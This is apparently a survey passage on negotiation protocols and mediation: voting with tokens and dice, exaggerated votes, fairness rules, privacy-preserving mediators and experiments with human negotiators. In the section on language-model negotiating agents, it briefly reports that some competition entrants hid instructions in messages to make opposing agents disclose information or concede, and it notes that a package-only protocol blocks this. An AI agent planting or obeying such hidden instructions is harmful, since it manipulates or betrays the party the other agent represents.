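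The parties start with a random draft and two tokens each. They take turns proposing a change to one issue, usually the one that helps the proposer most. The proposer states whether its preference is strong or weak, and the other side votes to accept or reject the change, also marking its vote as strong or weak. They add up the votes on the mediator's scale, which runs from +1 for a strong accept to −2 for a strong reject, and adopt the change if the sum is zero or more. If the sum is negative, they roll dice that both can see, and the chance of adopting the change falls over time on a schedule they agreed in advance.

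A party that overrides the other's vote to get a change adopted must give the other a token. A party with no tokens left cannot override the other until the other has overridden it. If each party starts with two tokens, neither can be more than two overrides ahead. The bargaining ends when neither party can find another improvement to propose.

Suppose that in the buyer's order, a party calls a change strong if it is more than 40 points, and the random draft has a low price, slow delivery and a short warranty.

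| Proposal | Sum of votes | Draft if adopted (buyer, supplier) | Tokens (buyer, supplier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 20, 40 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer: fast delivery | 1 − 1 = 0 | 70, 25 | 1, 3 |
| Supplier: high price | 1 − 1 = 0 | 50, 85 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer: long warranty | 0 − 1 = −1 | 80, 60 | 1, 3 |

The parties adopt the first two changes automatically, as the mediator did from the same draft. They roll the dice to decide on the warranty change, which would be accepted about 37% of the time at a temperature of 1. The draft is efficient whether or not that change is accepted.

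On Klein and colleagues' linked contracts, this method averaged 99% of the best total score, the same as the annealing mediator. It took about 200 exchanges, while the mediator took 2,500 proposals. At one exchange a minute, two people would finish in a little over three hours instead of almost 42. The method needs fewer exchanges because each party knows which changes it would like, whereas the mediator had to guess. But each party has to compare all the possible one-clause changes before every proposal, which is easy for a program but not for a person with a hundred clauses.

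This result is hard to reconcile with Klein and Robu's claim, made more than twenty years later, that complex deals almost always need a mediator. The contracts were as complex as any in the mediated tests, and dice worked as well as a mediator for getting the search past drafts that one or both parties disliked.

The result does not show that the method would work if parties exaggerated their preferences to gain an advantage. Tokens should discourage a party from calling all its preferences strong, because it would use them up on changes that benefit it little and have none left for important ones. Klein and colleagues tested this argument with a mediator that kept the number of overrides roughly equal, but report no such test for the version with dice. They also had no proof that honest voting is the best strategy in either version, and thought a proof would require new mathematical techniques.

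The parties also learn more about each other than they would through a mediator who kept their votes private. Over 200 exchanges, each sees about a hundred changes that the other side wants and how strongly it wants them. This matters little if the parties never deal again and the rules bind them to the end. But a supplier that could leave the protocol halfway and return to ordinary haggling would know a lot about the buyer's priorities. The parties could hide their votes in a sealed program or by encryption, though this would make the procedure more complicated.

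### Language models that bargain for people

The programs described so far exchange packages and votes in a fixed format. Agents built on language models can also ask questions, give reasons and bluff, as people do. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held an international competition in which entrants wrote instructions for such agents, then ran well over 100,000 negotiations between them. Warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, tended to get better results. Dominant agents tended to claim a larger share. Long conversations more often ended without a deal.

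This fits the negotiator's dilemma that Lax and Sebenius described. Questions help to reveal joint gains, and pressure helps to claim them. Some entrants also hid instructions in their agent's messages to make the opposing agent disclose information or give way, a tactic that human negotiators do not have to worry about. A protocol that lets the parties send only packages and votes would block this, with or without a mediator.

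The competition compared the entrants' agents with one another, not with a mediator working on the same cases. Its results are therefore better evidence of which bargaining styles succeed than of how much value negotiators miss by bargaining directly. Much more capable models have appeared since, and they may be better at working out what an opponent wants.

### Putting both sides to the same test

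The figures for direct and mediated bargaining mostly come from different problems. The dice protocol was applied to 100 clauses linked in pairs, the furniture programs to six issues with ten settlements each, and Li and colleagues' method to preferences without circular links. Almost all the programs also followed the strategies their designers gave them. A fair test would run both kinds of protocol on the same linked contracts, including some with links among three or more issues, and give each the same number of messages.

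The agents in such a test should be free to exaggerate, hold out or walk away. Their designers could compete to score highest for their own side, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, so that any weakness in the rules would soon appear. The score sheets should include private reservation values, because a protocol that finds the best package may still fail when each party pretends to have a better offer elsewhere.

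The most useful comparison would change one thing at a time. Researchers could run the dice protocol once with open votes and once with a sealed program that shows the parties only the current draft. If the sealed version produced better deals, the advantage would come from confidentiality, as Raiffa argued. Researchers could then replace the dice with a mediator that uses the same votes to choose proposals. If that improved the deals further, and the improvement grew with the number of links, the computer scientists would have evidence that a mediator helps with the search itself.

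## Whether the parties are honest and the mediator is fair

Klein and colleagues' annealing mediator reached 99% of the best total score when both parties voted honestly. But it could not check whether votes marked strong really were, so a party could mark all its votes strong to push through changes that barely helped it and block changes that barely hurt it.

### Votes that are always strong

Suppose the buyer in the three-issue order does this late in the talks, when the mediator almost never continues from a rejected draft. The draft has a low price, slow delivery and a short warranty, and is worth 20 points to the buyer and 40 to the supplier. An honest vote is strong only if more than 40 points are at stake.

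The mediator first proposes fast delivery, and the buyer's strong accept outweighs the supplier's weak reject, as it would have with honest voting. The mediator then proposes a long warranty. An honest buyer would vote weak accept, and the supplier's weak reject would stop the change, but the exaggerating buyer votes strong accept and gets the warranty. When the mediator proposes a high price, the buyer turns an honest weak reject into a strong one and blocks it. The draft is now worth 100 points to the buyer and nothing to the supplier.

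A supplier with the right to refuse the final text would refuse this one, so a party that exaggerates can lose the whole deal. In the 100-clause simulation, nobody walks away, and exaggerating benefited the party that did it. Klein and colleagues then changed the mediator so that it kept a running balance of each side's overrides. The results below give the total as a percentage of the best possible total, and each party's score as a percentage of its own best.

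| | Original mediator | Mediator that balances overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | total 99%; 84% each | total 98%; 84% each |
| One exaggerates | total 93%; exaggerator 93%, honest party 66% | total 92%; exaggerator 78%, honest party 81% |
| Both exaggerate | total 92%; 81% each | total 91%; 79% each |

With the original mediator, a party does better by exaggerating, whether or not the other party is honest. It gets 93% instead of 84% against an honest party, and 81% instead of 66% against an exaggerator. But if both exaggerate, each gets 81%, less than the 84% each would get if both were honest. The researchers had moved the annealing into the mediator to escape a prisoner's dilemma, but the vote strengths created another one.

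Limiting the number of strong votes does not solve this. With a low limit, honest parties run out of strong votes and the mediator loses information it needs. With a high limit, an exaggerator can save its strong votes for the end, then win a long series of changes that the other party can no longer counter. Requiring equal numbers of overrides over the whole negotiation was not enough either.

The running balance works because it applies at every moment. In the test, neither party could ever be more than three overrides ahead. An exaggerator soon uses up this lead on changes that bring it little, and must then wait until the other party wins an override. Its own strong rejects make the wait longer. An honest party uses its overrides almost entirely on changes it values highly. Honesty is therefore the better choice whether the opponent is honest or exaggerates, though the advantage over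 an exaggerating strategy is small when the opponent exaggerates (81% versus 79%).

Klein and colleagues found the same pattern whether a party exaggerated all the time, at random or only near the end. These were simulations, and other lies may still help a party. For example, a party could vote weak reject on a change it likes when it expects the other side to vote strong accept. The change would go through anyway but would count as an override for the other side.

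### A budget for claims

The economists Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved a related result for a different setting in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. They ration what the parties may claim across many similar decisions. "Linking" means putting those decisions under one budget, and the issues must not affect each other's value.

In one of their examples, put into dollars here, a seller values an object at $10, $30, $50, $70 or $90 and a buyer values it at $20, $40, $60, $80 or $100, all equally likely. They would like to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at a price halfway between the two. With a single object, this fails because a buyer who values it at $100 and faces an honest seller gains $25 on average by saying so and $33 by claiming $60. No other rule would secure every profitable sale either, for the reason Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

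With 500 such objects, each side could be required to report each of its five possible values exactly 100 times. A buyer who reports $60 for an object worth $100 must then report too high a value for another, perhaps $100 for an object worth $60.

| Buyer's average gain | Honest reports | Reports swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Object worth $100 | $25 | $33 |
| Object worth $60 | $9 | −$15 |
| Both together | $34 | $18 |

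The buyer's payments depend only on its reports, so swapping the reports doesn't change its expected payments. The swap only makes the buyer more likely to buy the object it values less.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for many kinds of decisions, as long as the rule for making them is efficient on average. As the number of decisions grows, the parties' scores approach what they would get if everyone told the truth. A party that is as truthful as its budget allows comes close to that score whatever the others do. The method also doesn't require comparing one party's points with another's.

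The budget forces a few lies, because a buyer may by chance value 110 of the objects at $100, more than the budget allows. The share of decisions affected falls with the square root of the number of decisions, so quadrupling the number roughly halves the share. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for buyers and sellers, with losses that shrink exponentially. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original definition of "approximately truthful", which was too strict, but the theorem still holds.

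Bad luck could also leave a party worse off than if it had not taken part, as when a seller values all 500 objects at $70 or more. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each side withdraw once it sees the results, but it must withdraw from all the decisions or none, because a party that could choose which sales to cancel would risk less by making a false report.

The theorem requires many separate decisions of the same kind, and someone must know how often each value occurs. The 100-clause contract is a single deal in which every clause affects the value of the others, so the theorem does not prove that Klein and colleagues' mediator keeps parties honest.

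A budget of points also does not protect a single deal with independent issues from misreporting. In the buyer's order, each side already has 100 points to spread over three issues. Suppose a mediator gives each issue to the side that reports more points for it. If both are honest, the buyer gets fast delivery and a long warranty, and the deal scores 80 for the buyer and 60 for the supplier. But a supplier that roughly knows the buyer's priorities can report 50 points for price instead of 60, and 35 for the warranty instead of 25. It then wins both the price and the warranty, where the buyer reported only 30, and its true score rises from 60 to 85. Jackson and Sonnenschein's parties cannot do this because they do not know which decisions the other side cares about most.

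### The mediator's choice of improvement

Even if both parties are honest, the mediator can decide who gains more. From the draft at (20, 40), it can propose (50, 85) or (80, 60), and both parties would vote for either. The first adds 30 points for the buyer and 45 for the supplier, while the second adds 60 for the buyer and 20 for the supplier. If each party can veto a loss, whichever package is proposed first is final, because both are efficient and any change that helped one party would hurt the other. A mediator who favours the supplier can therefore propose (50, 85) first and win a unanimous vote.

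An annealing mediator can more easily favour one party, because it can ignore votes. The running balance limits this, and the version that uses dice removes the mediator's discretion. A program can also be unfair without anyone intending it. AutoMed's proposals, for example, disadvantage the party that concedes.

#### An experiment with biased drafts

Raiffa suspected that the first draft of a single negotiating text strongly influences the final one. *The Impact of a Biased Starting Position in a Single Negotiation Text* (Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues, 1995) tested this with business students in Helsinki and Las Cruces, New Mexico.

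In Helsinki, 20 pairs played labour and management, with score sheets for wages, holidays, job security and fringe benefits. Each pair received four successive drafts. Every draft was better for both sides than the one before, and the fourth was efficient. The pairs could accept the fourth draft or continue bargaining by themselves. Some pairs received drafts that favoured one side throughout, while others received a biased first draft and later ones that corrected the bias.

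Eight pairs had drafts that stayed biased, and seven of them settled on a deal that favoured the side the drafts had favoured. When the fourth draft gave labour 124 points and management 64, the settlements averaged 107 and 87. When it gave labour 62 and management 126, they averaged 90 and 111. The students bargained away about two thirds of the gap. The researchers found that a biased first draft had no effect on the outcome when later drafts corrected the bias.

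Thirteen of the 20 pairs replaced the fourth draft with a deal of their own, but in nine of those cases, another package would have been better for both parties. A party may be right to suspect that an efficient proposal is biased, but still lose joint gains by rewriting it.

In Las Cruces, 21 pairs bargained over a temporary job in Europe, using their own preferences. They answered questions on a computer about which improvements mattered most, and the experimenter used the computer to help prepare the drafts. Of the 15 pairs with biased drafts, 14 reached a deal that favored the same side as the drafts. The measure is rougher than in Helsinki because it counts a step in salary the same as a step in holidays, regardless of which mattered more to the student.

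In the biased cases, 21 of the 30 students correctly identified the bias, but noticing it had no significant effect on their deals. Of the 12 students who received neutral drafts, 10 thought them biased. Whether parties complain of unfairness is therefore poor evidence of whether a mediator is fair. Korhonen and colleagues suggest that the students treated the mediator's proposal as authoritative and as an anchor. Once a draft is efficient, any correction also requires one side to accept a loss.

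#### Writing a neutral first draft

Korhonen and colleagues compare ten ways to produce a neutral first draft but don't recommend one. For example, the parties could toss a coin for each issue, take turns settling issues in their own favour, or start from the middle of every range. Tossing a coin is fair on average, but bad luck can give one side a terrible draft and make that side less willing to cooperate.

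They also favour first drafts that are bad for both sides, since these leave the most room for joint gains. One way to write such a draft is to give each issue to the side that ranks it lower. In the buyer's order, the buyer gets the low price and the supplier gets slow delivery. Both rank the warranty second, so a coin toss might decide it. If the supplier wins, the draft is (20, 40), from which the mediator can steer the parties to either efficient package. A fair mediator also needs a rule for where to stop.

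### Rules for choosing among efficient packages

*Mediation with Incomplete Information* points out that real mediators do not have complete information about both sides' preferences. Even a mediator with complete information would have to choose a standard of fairness.

Three common rules pick the package with the highest total score, the highest Nash product (the parties' gains over their reservation values, multiplied together), or the highest score for the worse-off party. In the buyer's order, all three choose the long warranty, (80, 60), over the short one, (50, 85). But suppose the supplier had spread 200 points instead of 100, which would change the unit of its scores but not its preferences. The table shows the values each rule compares, with the short warranty first. The supplier's reservation value of 40 doubles or halves along with its points.

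| Rule | Original points | Supplier's points doubled | Supplier's points halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 135 or 140: long | 220 or 200: short | 92.5 or 110: long |
| Nash product | 450 or 800: long | 900 or 1,600: long | 225 or 400: long |
| Worse-off party's score | 50 or 60: long | 50 or 80: long | 42.5 or 30: short |

Doubling the supplier's points reverses the choice by total score, and halving them reverses the choice by the worse-off party's score. Neither change affects the choice by Nash product, because every deal's product is multiplied by the same number. Parties who use either of the other rules must first agree on a common scale, such as 100 points each. The Nash product needs no common scale, but it depends on the reservation values, which the supplier can overstate, as it did with Raiffa's Norman Altman.

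The Nash product has another weakness when issues are linked. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010), in *A Secure and Fair Protocol that Addresses Weaknesses of the Nash Bargaining*, show that several packages can then tie for the highest product, and that all of them can be poor by other standards. Suppose the efficient packages bring the two parties these gains:

| Package | Gains | Total gain | Product | Smaller gain |
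|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 and 45 | 65 | 900 | 20 |
| B | 45 and 20 | 65 | 900 | 20 |
| C | 29 and 29 | 58 | 841 | 29 |
| D | 5 and 100 | 105 | 500 | 5 |

A and B tie for the highest Nash product, although C is more equal and D has a much higher total. The parties could toss a coin between A and B, which would give each an average gain of 32.5, more than C offers. Both would have to accept the gamble and honour the result. If they could pay each other and their points measured the same thing, D would be best for both, because the second party could hand over half of the total. Fujita and colleagues instead have the mediator find the efficient packages first and then choose among them using the researchers' own fairness criterion.

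Researchers do not agree on a rule either. A paper by Marsa-Maestre and others in *ACAN2009*, a workshop volume edited by Ito, Zhang and colleagues (2009), takes the highest Nash product as the best possible contract, while the bidding mediator it builds on looks for the highest total. A mediator can therefore score badly in a test because the test uses a different rule. In a real negotiation, the parties would do best to agree on the rule before they fill in their score sheets, when neither knows which package the rule will favour.

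### Hiding preferences from the mediator

Parties may lie to a mediator or refuse to answer because they fear it will pass on what they tell it. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2008), in *A Preliminary Result on Secure and Scalable Protocols for Multiple Issue Negotiation Problems*, describe a mediator that secretly works with one party and leaks the other's scores, which would weaken the other party in every later negotiation. They propose dividing the mediator's job among several programs so that none has access to a whole score.

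Suppose two mediators want the total score of the package worth 50 points to the buyer and 85 to the supplier. The buyer picks a secret random number, say 7. It sends the first mediator its score plus this number, 57, and the second its score plus twice the number, 64. The supplier does the same with −4 and sends 81 and 77. The first mediator's numbers add up to 138 and the second's to 141. The second sum includes both random numbers one more time than the first, so the random numbers add up to 141 − 138 = 3, and the total score is 138 − 3 = 135. The mediators have found the total without learning either score. The actual protocol does this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one mediator's share reveals nothing about the score.

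If these two mediators pooled their shares, they could work out both scores. The parties can make such a conspiracy less likely by requiring more mediators for each calculation. But this slows the search, because each mediator also searches part of the range of packages and has to pause whenever it helps with another's calculation.

The method protects each party's score less well when there are only two parties. Every mediator learns the total, so a supplier colluding with just one of them can subtract its own 85 points from the total of 135 to get the buyer's score. With six parties, as in the researchers' tests, the same subtraction gives only the combined score of the other five.

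Secrecy also requires a lot of communication, because the parties must send new shares for every package that a mediator examines. When the mediators searched by annealing, the number of shares grew exponentially with the number of issues. The "take it or leave it" protocol requires less communication and uses no shares. The mediator asks whether each party prefers a neighbouring package to the current one and moves to the package with the most support. This hides the parties' scores but reveals part of their ranking. The protocol also reached lower totals, and with few parties it soon stops finding improvements.

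Fujita and colleagues combined the two methods. The mediators first use simple votes to find a fairly good package, then ask for shares to improve it. In 100 simulated negotiations per setting, the combined method needed far fewer shares than the fully secret search and reached higher totals than voting alone. *Secure and Scalable Protocols for Multiple Issues Negotiations* (2010) also reports that the combined method needs less communication. Sehgal (2005) studied similar trade-offs in a thesis on computing the efficient frontier with little disclosure, with and without a mediator.

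Parties can also treat disclosure as something to reward. Fujita (2011), in *Automated Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocols for Highly Nonlinear Utility Space*, counts one unit of lost privacy for every package whose score a party reveals. In his version of the bidding protocol, if the bids do not overlap, every party lowers its threshold for bidding, and those that have revealed least lower theirs most:

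reduction = 100 × (units revealed by the others) / (units revealed by everyone).

The party that has revealed the most concedes the least. If three parties have revealed 500, 300 and 200 units, for example, they lower their thresholds by 50, 70 and 80 points. Revealing more was also an advantage in Fujita's simulations of the protocol with representatives, where the representatives scored higher than the parties they represented, which had revealed less.

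None of these protections stops a party from lying about its scores. A buyer that adds 30 points to its score for every package with a long warranty can split the false scores into shares as easily as true ones, and the mediators will compute a wrong total even if they follow the protocol. Secrecy makes the lie harder to catch because nobody else sees the buyer's score sheet. The parties could build a check into the secret calculation, such as a rule that each side's points must add up to 100, but every check adds to the computing and messages that the protocol already requires.

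## Experiments with people and human mediators

Unlike a program that votes on drafts using exact scores, a person may have only a rough idea of what a package is worth and may misjudge what the other side wants. To measure how much joint gain a pair has missed, most experimenters therefore give their subjects score sheets, as Raiffa did with his students.

A mediator could affect whether the parties reach a deal, how much of the possible joint gain the deal captures, and how satisfied they are with it. These outcomes may not improve together. For example, a buyer and a supplier who split the difference on every issue may both be pleased with a deal that misses some of the joint gain.

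### Missing what both sides want

The clearest failures occur when both sides want the same thing. Leigh Thompson ran a negotiation simulation with eight issues, and both sides preferred the same outcome on two of them. According to *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003), 39% of the pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two issues. Those who did agree on it often believed they had beaten the other side.

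Suppose the buyer and the supplier also have to choose between pallets and crates, and pallets are worth 10 extra points to each. A buyer who assumes that the supplier wants crates may concede them in return for something else, and both then lose 10 points. This loss comes from a mistake about what the other side wants, and the negotiator's dilemma explains little of it. A cunning supplier might pretend to dislike pallets to get a concession for accepting them, but the goods would still arrive on pallets.

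Thompson and Hastie (1990) found in *Social perception in negotiation* that most negotiators begin by expecting the other side's interests to be the exact opposite of their own. They distinguish two errors. In the incompatibility error, a negotiator fails to see that the other side wants the same outcome. In the fixed-sum error, a negotiator assumes that the other side gives the issues the same relative importance, which would leave nothing to trade. The two errors were unrelated, so a buyer who discovers the shared preference for pallets may still miss the chance to trade price for delivery.

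People can correct these beliefs while they bargain. Thompson and Hastie found that most of this learning happened in the first few minutes, and that negotiators who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In another paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, the same researchers report that many negotiators gave up the fixed-sum assumption during the talks and discovered joint gains, while those who kept it did worse.

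*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on deals that left both sides worse off than another available deal would have. Usually the parties had not noticed that their interests were compatible, but sometimes they had noticed and still accepted the worse deal. A mediator who only pointed out the shared interest would not have helped those pairs.

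Negotiators also often miss trades that would benefit both sides. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) analysed anonymous web negotiations between people playing a bicycle maker and a parts supplier. They bargained over price, delivery time, payment time and returns, with 180 possible packages. Participants decided how much each issue mattered to them, and the INSPIRE system turned their answers into scores. Of the 528 participants who reached a deal, 318 (60%) had an inefficient one. This figure measures how often people missed joint gains, not how large those gains were, because it counts a slightly inefficient deal the same as a very inefficient one.

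### Closing the gap without help

Fatima and colleagues' programs could reach efficient deals only by bargaining over whole packages, and people also seem to do better that way. In *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) combined 42 samples covering 1,728 negotiations and compared how often negotiators made offers on several issues at once with their joint gains.

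| Type of offer | Correlation with joint gains |
|---|---|
| Several issues at once | 0.31 |
| One issue at a time | −0.23 |
| Both types counted together | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.31 means that the use of package offers accounts for about a tenth of the variation in joint gains. The correlation was close to zero in the seven samples of MBA students but strong among executives.

Package offers help partly because they reveal priorities indirectly. Suppose the buyer first demands a low price, fast delivery and a long warranty, and then offers to pay the high price if it can keep the other two. The supplier can infer that price matters least to the buyer. If the buyer had haggled over price alone, a concession would have revealed nothing about how much it valued delivery or the warranty. Some negotiators reach good packages without inferring priorities. They try many combinations that give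 them the same profit before they lower their demands, and eventually one suits the other side.

Raiffa wanted a mediator for parties who cannot safely tell each other their preferences. Yao and colleagues tested such parties. Among 48 pairs of Chinese senior managers, those who trusted others least made more package offers than those who trusted others most. Managers who made such offers and also tended to consider things as a whole understood the other side's priorities better and achieved higher joint gains. A further experiment that manipulated trust gave the same results. Package offers thus give distrustful negotiators a partial substitute for a confidential mediator.

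The 42 samples alone cannot show that package offers cause joint gains, because two people who have already told each other their priorities will naturally put the resulting trade into a package. Yao and colleagues controlled for how much information the parties shared, and the correlation stayed at 0.31.

Experiments that impose the agenda give stronger evidence of cause. In *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had groups of three negotiate three issues with five possible settlements each. Groups that discussed whole packages reached mutually beneficial deals more often than groups that settled the issues in sequence. The groups that had to follow a sequence and could decide by majority did worst. Under those rules, two members can outvote the third on one issue after another before the third can offer a trade. But a rule that closes each issue before opening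 the next makes trades very hard, so these results are better evidence of the harm done by such a rule than of what people do when free to choose.

Other advice for negotiators has weaker support. Bazerman recommends presenting three different packages that are equally good for oneself and watching which one the other side dislikes most. Yao and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Geoffrey Leonardelli and others in which opening with several packages pulled the talks more strongly towards the opener's figures but had mixed effects on joint gains. In *Language effects on bargaining* (2020), groups achieved higher joint gains if they talked about what each side stood to gain or used the experimenters' visual aids. Talking about losses and one's own interests was associated with a larger share of what might be a smaller total. These findings were also correlations, but they fit the negotiator's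 dilemma because creating value and claiming it went with different kinds of language.

### What an outsider sees

A neutral person may notice joint gains even without being told either side's secrets. In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice that the two sides had compatible interests. High involvement made observers who sided with one party less accurate, but it made neutral observers more accurate. A highly involved adviser who wants one side to win may therefore notice less than an equally involved mediator who favours neither.

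People may also be more willing to consider a proposal on its merits when it comes from an outsider. Bazerman describes a 1990 study by the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger, who asked Americans about a proposal to reduce nuclear arms. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought that it strongly favoured the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan, only 27% thought that it favoured the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that people judge a proposal less favourably when it comes from an opponent. It does not show how they would judge a mediator's proposal, because the comparison was with their own president. Their opinion of a proposal from a neutral country might have been somewhere in between.

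### Mediators and the number of deals

There is fairly good evidence that third parties help people to agree at all. Dickinson and Hunnicutt (2005), in *Does fact-finding promote settlement?*, studied fact-finders, who hear a dispute and recommend terms that neither side has to accept. In theory, a recommendation could make the parties less willing to compromise, because it makes the outcome of a failed negotiation less uncertain and so less feared. It could also help them settle by giving them an obvious point on which to agree. In the bargaining experiments, the second effect was stronger, and recommendations significantly increased voluntary settlements.

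A recommendation can do this whether it is good or bad. If a fact-finder recommended that the buyer and supplier split all three issues, they might well sign at (50, 50). This would raise the settlement rate, but the two would still miss the joint gains available in the order.

The effect of a third party also depends on its role. In *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* (Bazerman, Neale and colleagues, 1992), people bargained over the price of a property by themselves, with an agent or with a mediator. With an agent, the selling price was higher and more negotiations ended without a sale. A mediator did not affect the price. As in Raiffa's halfway-house sale, price was the only issue, so a pair could waste value only by failing to agree. In that sense, the agent reduced the joint gain. With only one issue, the experiment cannot show whether a mediator helps people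 find trades between issues.

Larsen and colleagues studied used-car negotiations, which are stronger evidence about practice than any classroom exercise. But they have the same limitation, because buyers and sellers of a used car bargain mainly over price. Every negotiation also had a mediator, so the researchers could only compare good mediators with poor ones.

### Mediators and the quality of deals

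Some common mediation tactics can make a deal worse. In simulated negotiations with 374 people from Hong Kong and the United States, a person playing a corporate official mediated. When the mediator urged the negotiators to show concern for each other, their joint outcomes fell. Joint outcomes also fell when the mediator proposed moderate goals instead of high ones, although the negotiators then thought better of the mediator.

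The three-issue order suggests why modest goals could have that effect. If each side aims for 50 points, splitting every issue evenly satisfies both, so they have no reason to keep looking. If each side aims for 60, that split satisfies neither, and they have to find a trade, such as the high price for fast delivery and a long warranty. Concern for the other side can also lead to an early compromise, because each side politely gives way on every issue.

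A mediator can therefore raise satisfaction and lower joint gain with the same advice. Negotiators cannot easily notice the loss, because neither sees the other's score sheet and a deal that meets a modest goal feels like a success. A mediator who depends on the parties' goodwill for future work has some reason to give the advice anyway.

Satisfaction also depends on factors unrelated to the terms. In *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* (2026), men were less satisfied than women after negotiating, and liked their counterparts less. The difference in liking was just as large when the researchers controlled for each person's score. These negotiations had no mediator, but parties who praise their mediator in a survey may likewise do so simply because they enjoyed the conversation.

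Mediators can do better by proposing efficient packages, but the parties have to accept them. In Korhonen and colleagues' Helsinki experiment, the fourth draft was always efficient, yet only 3 of the 20 pairs accepted it at once. The other 17 kept bargaining, for about five more offers on average, and 4 of them eventually returned to the draft. Pairs who had received a biased draft had a reason to reopen it, but 5 of the 12 pairs with an even one, worth 103 points to each side, also settled on something else. Each time, one side gained and the other lost. Two of these deals gave labour 116 and 118 points and management 42 and 63, although another package would have given both sides more, with 124 for labour and 64 for management.

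The experimenters had fixed all the drafts in advance, so no mediator could respond to a complaint, explain a proposal or point out that another package would suit both sides better than the pair's own version. A live mediator might have kept more pairs on the frontier. The mediators in the 374-person simulation did talk to the parties, but that experiment compared one kind of advice with another rather than mediated pairs with unmediated ones.

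### Most people decline to improve a signed deal

Raiffa's post-settlement procedure should be easier to accept than a mediator's draft, because the signed deal protects both sides. INSPIRE uses a very similar procedure. When two participants sign an inefficient deal, the program, which holds both score sheets, displays up to five efficient packages. The participants can accept one, propose others or keep the signed deal, and neither can end up with less than that deal gave them.

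| Stage | Participants |
|---|---|
| Reached a deal | 528 |
| Deal was inefficient | 318 |
| Tried to improve it | 66 |
| Chose an efficient package | about 40 |

Only 21% of the participants who could have improved their deal tried to, and 61% of those who tried chose an efficient package. About one in eight of the participants with an inefficient deal therefore reached an efficient one, although some others may have made smaller improvements.

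Fear of disclosure is very unlikely to be the reason, because the program already had everyone's scores and nobody had to reveal anything further to see the proposals. The participants who declined also didn't dismiss the scores as meaningless. About 65% of them rated the scores extremely or very useful, compared with about 60% of those who went on, a difference too small to be significant.

Cray and Kersten compared how the two groups had bargained. Those who tried to improve their deal had made more offers and had more often attached a message to an offer. The groups did not differ in the number or length of their messages, how friendly they found the other side, or how much time they had left. Perhaps exchanging reasoned offers makes people inclined to keep negotiating. Or a long series of offers may be a sign of a hard negotiation, after which people are less content with what they have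 signed.

The participants were playing a role, and the extra points brought them no money. A company that stood to save a million dollars would presumably take a second look at its deal, and might employ someone to insist on it. INSPIRE only displayed a page with an invitation, whereas Raiffa imagined an analyst who interviews both sides and explains what each could gain. Cray and Kersten's results are thus a fair test of whether people will improve a deal once it is safe and easy to do so, and mostly they will not. The results don't show how many would do so if someone they trusted urged them to.

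### From the laboratory to real disputes

Critics of this research often point out that its subjects are students. This objection has limited force against the findings on missed joint gains, because a third of the samples that Yao and colleagues combined consisted of executives, and package offers were associated with higher joint gains among them too. The objection is stronger against the experiments on mediation, where students or research assistants often mediate without any training. In Casella and colleagues' experiment, for instance, participants acting as mediators secured peace less often than a computer did.

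Assigned score sheets may distort the results more. They let the experimenter measure joint gains exactly, but they also spare the parties the work of deciding what they want. Raiffa's uncertain vice-president could not have filled in such a sheet, and helping him do so might be the most useful thing a mediator could do. A fixed sheet also rules out new issues, so nobody in these experiments could have split one issue into two, as Kissinger did with control of the road. These experiments may therefore underestimate what a skilled mediator adds.

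In Las Cruces, Korhonen and colleagues let people use their own preferences, which brings back some of that realism but makes the results less precise. They could show that 4 of the 21 deals were clearly inefficient, but could not tell whether the other 17 were efficient.

Real disputes have higher stakes but no score sheets, so researchers usually count settlements. *The role of mediation in solving medical disputes in China* (2020) reports that 89% of the mediated disputes between patients and hospitals ended without going to court, after 87 days on average. Disputes over larger sums, and those in which a patient had died, were less likely to settle. Part of the success came from clarifying the medical and legal facts and persuading people to drop unreasonable demands, which is different from finding trades. The settlement rate also does not show how many of these disputes would have settled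 without a mediator.

Comparing mediated disputes with unmediated ones would not show whether mediators help, because the parties do not send disputes to mediators at random. Suppose 80 of 100 disputes are easy and 20 are hard. Without a mediator, the parties would settle 95% of the easy disputes and 30% of the hard ones. With a mediator, they would settle 50% of the hard ones. If only the hard disputes go to mediation, the settlement rate is 50% with a mediator and 95% without, so mediation looks harmful even though it prevented four lawsuits. If instead only people already willing to compromise agree to mediation, it will look better than it is. Researchers could avoid both errors by assigning disputes to mediation at random, but they would still have to ask both sides afterwards, in confidence, whether some other deal would have suited them better.

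## Programs that mediate between people

A program can apply exactly the same rules to any number of pairs of negotiators, and researchers can assign pairs to it at random, so its effects are easier to measure than a human mediator's. But unlike the negotiators in Klein and colleagues' simulations, people seldom arrive with a finished score sheet, and they can ignore whatever the program proposes.

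### Past cases and private score sheets

PERSUADER, one of the earliest mediation programs, worked on labour disputes. According to *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation* (Sycara, 1988), it drew on past cases and on estimates of how each side valued the issues. It dealt with the company and the union separately. If one side rejected a settlement, the program either changed the settlement or used arguments to change that side's opinion of it. This persuasion makes joint gains hard to measure, because a union that changes its mind also changes how it scores a settlement. *Resolving Adversarial Conflicts*, also by Sycara, describes only hypothetical negotiations.

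*Computer-Assisted Negotiation of Multiobjective Water Resources Conflicts* (Thiessen and Loucks, 1992) describes ICANS, a program from Cornell University for conflicts over water. Each party privately enters the settlements it would consider, how much it values each, and what it could expect without a deal. The program calculates whether any package would leave every party better off than no deal, and looks for the efficient ones.

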